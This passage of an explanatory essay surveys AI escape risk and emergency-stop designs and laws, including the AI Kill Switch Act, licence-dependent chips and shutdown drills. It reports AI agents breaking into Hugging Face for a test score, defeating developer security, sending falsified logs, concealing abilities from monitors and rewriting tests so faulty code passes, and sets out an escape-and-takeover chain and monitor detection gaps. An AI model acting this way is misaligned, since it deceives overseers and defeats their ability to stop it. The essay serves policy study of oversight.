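5. It can survive without people to maintain its hardware.
6. People fail to contain it in time.

Publishing the weights is enough for the first link. The replication tests provide some evidence for the second, but so far only under easy conditions. There is much less evidence for the third. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious harm in pursuit of a test score, but nobody has shown that they still had a goal once the test was over. The fifth looks hardest today, because people supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centres need. An AI could still do enormous damage without the fifth link, but it would be destroying the support it depends on.

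Suppose each link has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then holds with probability:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6%

A sceptic can use this calculation to show that long stories are usually false. But it treats the links as unrelated, and one fact, how capable the AI is, affects nearly all of them. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of a very capable AI, for which each link holds 90% of the time, and of a weak one, for which each holds 10% of the time. The average for a single link is still 50%, but now:

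0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

These numbers are invented, and neither result is a forecast. The seventeenfold difference between them comes entirely from whether the links fail together.

The sceptics' strongest argument is that a model capable of threatening a government needs scarce processors, which sit in data centres whose owners watch their electricity bills. Moving the model's weights and running copies of it also leaves traces. Defenders have AI too, usually newer models on more and better hardware, and they can share what they learn from one infected machine with everyone else. Watkins, in Live Science, expects the nearer danger to be criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Import AI imagines defensive agents that patrol the internet like white blood cells.

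The argument about scarce processors depends on size, though: small models escape the hardware shortage, and they are getting better.

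## Emergency-stop laws and designs for AI

An AI that still runs on identifiable computers is easier to stop than one that has spread. Even then, someone has to decide which part to switch off, reach whoever controls it and have the authority to order the shutdown. In 2026, American politicians proposed several laws to settle these matters before an emergency.

### Where somebody could intervene

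Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) examines what the equivalent would be for AI. The analysis, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes several levels at which people could intervene, from the chips to the software. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the AI's developer.

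Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, work out who would have to act as milder measures fail. Combining the two analyses gives roughly this picture:

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who holds the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | End one agent's session | Block the software that runs the agents | The company using it, or its supplier |
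| Model access | Suspend one account | Stop the model for every user | Developer or cloud provider |
| Network | Block one address | Cut connections between many addresses | Internet providers and exchanges |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator |
| Electricity | – | Cut the site off from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government |

Some of these switches are already on sale. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers one for agent software. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, explains that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The switch blocks the credentials the agent needs to work.

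A narrow stop, such as cancelling an agent's passwords and accounts, does little damage but depends on accurate information. Colgan and colleagues point out that an agent may hold passwords and accounts that no human knows about. Cancelling the known ones would then leave it running. Shutting down the whole data centre stops the agent wherever it is in the building, but also stops everybody else's programs.

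Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that the right emergency stop depends on the incident. Blocking an account or an address may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model. If an agent has left its test environment without its developer noticing, several owners may have to act together to apply several broader stops at once. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive action that would end it, and whom to call.

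### A narrow order that stopped everyone

By June 2026, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, so it turned both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

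Anthropic's off switch worked. But the company had no switch that separated Americans from everyone else, so it used the next broadest one.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard process for checking a security claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. According to Anthropic, the department gave no specific details of its concern in its letter. It is also unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed Amazon's findings. The government relied on export law, although the software stays in the United States when a foreigner sends a question to an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

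Nobody outside the government can say with confidence that the shutdown was a mistake. Customers lost the models for 18 days either way.

### Why cutting the power is slow

Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the electricity to an AI system fast enough, although this seems the surest way to stop one. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending its owner falsified logs. The original developer can't shut the agent down, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

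If the companies involved don't shut an AI down voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is a court order, which takes time. Even then, cutting the grid connection may not work, since data centres that lost theirs in two recent events kept running on backup power. Finding the site running the model could also be hard, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and many smaller sites can do it.

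Colgan and colleagues also warn against treating the levels as independent safeguards. An AI that acts against its operators might deceive the developer, take over the computers that would carry out a stop, and falsify the evidence that officials need. Several safeguards could then fail together, just as a shared fault can disable both destruct chains on a rocket.

### Chips that run only with a licence

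A different design would make the hardware stop unless somebody keeps allowing it to run. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a Washington research institute, for chips that would not work without a valid "operating license". In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes a similar idea from Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. Each data centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

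An AI could not keep such chips running by cutting off communications, because silence is what stops them. But the design also turns lost messages into shutdowns. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and one message in a million goes missing at random:

100,000 chips × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000,000 = 144 mistaken stops a day

If each chip stopped only after missing three messages in a row, randomly lost messages would almost never stop one, and a deliberate stop would take at most three minutes. But if the computers that send the messages failed for ten minutes, every chip would stop. A chip with a month-long licence could keep running through the failure, but an order to stop it could take a month to work unless officials could cancel the licence another way.

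Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Every country with access to advanced chips would also have to cooperate, since anyone wanting to avoid the licence could otherwise use chips that don't require one. Chips already in data centres would need replacing or modifying.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would apply to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product containing such a system. The company would be covered only if it also offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting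 the revenue of related companies. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill recognises four kinds:

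- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

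If the secretary determined that one of these had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would then check that it had, visiting the site if necessary.

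The bill lets the government give an order only after an incident. One supporter, quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that it would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the bill uses that phrase when it describes the capability that companies should maintain. The breadth of the fourth kind of incident partly makes up for this limit, because an AI can pursue an unintended goal long before anybody dies.

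Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules in general and $20 million a day for violating emergency orders. The larger fine adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would take in more than it paid in fines. The government could also go to court, which might matter more to such a company.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, Hall reports.

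### Other bills in Congress

In September John Kennedy, a Republican senator, sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The attempt failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His bill is probably Senate bill 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the kill-switch proposals. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

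The Stop Rogue AI Act, from 15 September, takes a milder approach. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes it as a bill to have the national standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. In November, three members of Congress outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a governance blog post by Bureau of AI, objects that the bill's published summary sets no standard of evidence for establishing such a danger.

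### California's order and recommendations

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Newsom revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. Newsom then appointed four outside experts to advise on a mandatory off switch and other measures (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

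*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations published on 18 November. Under them, the state would set safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

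The power to order a shutdown would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down, and to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them.

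### What the rules would have changed in July

Lieu's office presents the federal bill partly as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had the off switch that the bill would require, but its staff had no reason or rule to use it.

The reporting deadlines might have helped more. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on 27 June. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 29 June, leaving officials 12 days to ask questions before the extraction. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the activity as a reportable incident, which is doubtful, since its staff advised that the test need not stop.

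The federal bill also excludes incidents inside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in grew out of a test but happened outside the test environment, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. The bill is also unclear about how it treats unreleased models, such as the internal prototype that about 95% of the agents involved ran on. California's vetoed bill was clearer about unreleased models because its shutdown requirement began before training.

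### Britain and the European Union

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from the argument that a switch would still leave Britain exposed to systems "created in the US". This is a fair point about models that run on American servers, but a British switch would still work on a system in a British data centre, whoever had built it.

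Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a human overseer can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act originally applied this requirement to most of these systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

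The reference to a safe state is useful because stopping a system does not necessarily make it safe, as the Ethiopian crew found when they used the 737 MAX's cutout switches. But the requirement covers only particular uses of AI, so it does not require an off switch for every powerful model.

### When a shutdown costs more than the incident

A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases can't wait 18 days for it to come back. McEachran warns that an emergency shutdown could disrupt organisations around the world and that they need plans for one. The usual proposal is to prepare substitutes. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move work that depends on a model to a backup system or an earlier version.

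An earlier version helps only if it doesn't have the same fault, and a backup helps only if it doesn't run in the same data centre. A hospital also needs staff who can work without either. Even if the bill makes a developer provide an alternative, it can't make a hospital practise using it.

False alarms make broad stops much more expensive. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day, of which one in ten million is dangerous. It catches every dangerous run but also flags one harmless run in 100,000:

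false alarms: 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 a day

real alarms: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1 a day

Only about one alert in 100 is real. Ending a run for every alert would stop about 100 harmless runs for each dangerous one, which a company could easily tolerate. Shutting the model down for all users every time would mean about ten shutdowns a day. It therefore makes sense to use narrow stops on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for broad ones, as long as the danger grows slowly enough to leave time to check further.

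The switch may also go unused. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied last resorts against an AI that had spread, told Hall that companies' incentives "are just not aligned" with using a switch, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. This is a good argument for letting somebody outside the company order a shutdown.

### Abuse and hostile use

A government could use an emergency power against a company it dislikes. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser writes that some would call the Commerce Department's June order retaliation, though his argument doesn't depend on that claim.

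He replies that refusing to create a formal power leaves the informal ones in place. He proposes an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against political and industry pressure. His reply is partly persuasive, since the government took two models offline without a kill-switch law, but a new power is an improvement only if its limits are tighter than those on the old ones.

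Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who decides, but its trigger is much vaguer. For example, a coding assistant that rewrote a customer's tests so that its faulty program passed might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The Act's main protection is its requirement that the response be proportionate.

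A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be considered refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order, which might discourage careless ones.

Criminals or a hostile state could also try to operate the switch. If every advanced chip depended on one licensing office, an attacker who took over that office could shut down much of a country's AI at once. Agents that obey false shutdown requests have the same problem on a small scale. Digital signatures make requests harder to forge, and requiring two officials to approve a broad stop would protect against one stolen password. However, each extra check also makes stopping slower.

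### Models that the order can't reach

The federal bill would apply to some companies that sell access to other people's models. It might cover a large American cloud provider offering a Chinese open-weight model, if the model and the revenue were large enough. But it would not cover someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately, and a company in another country could ignore it.

This weakens the case for calling any such law a complete solution, but there is still a case for a local stop. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, and that the technical part is trivial: "You literally unplug a cable."

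### How to find out whether a stop works

Bureau of AI recommends that organisations record how each important system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks. Staff would first talk through an imagined emergency and then, where feasible, carry out a real stop. They would keep the results, including any failures.

A useful drill would start the clock when someone plants a sign of trouble, because starting with the order to stop leaves out the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do. Anthropic has tested detection separately. Scribner reports that the company's monitors faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time, and half were never caught.

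The drill would also have to include a search for anything still running afterwards. OpenAI found another version of its prototype six days after staff reported that the whole model family was off. The drill could also test whether the data centre operator can be reached at three in the morning, and whether a hospital can work for a day without the model.

Narrow stops are much easier to prove reliable than broad ones. Showing with 95% confidence that a stop works at least 95% of the time takes 59 drills without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for a rocket's destruct system. A company could end 59 individual test runs in an afternoon. If it shut down a whole data centre once a month, it would need almost five years to collect the same evidence, and by then it would be running different models.
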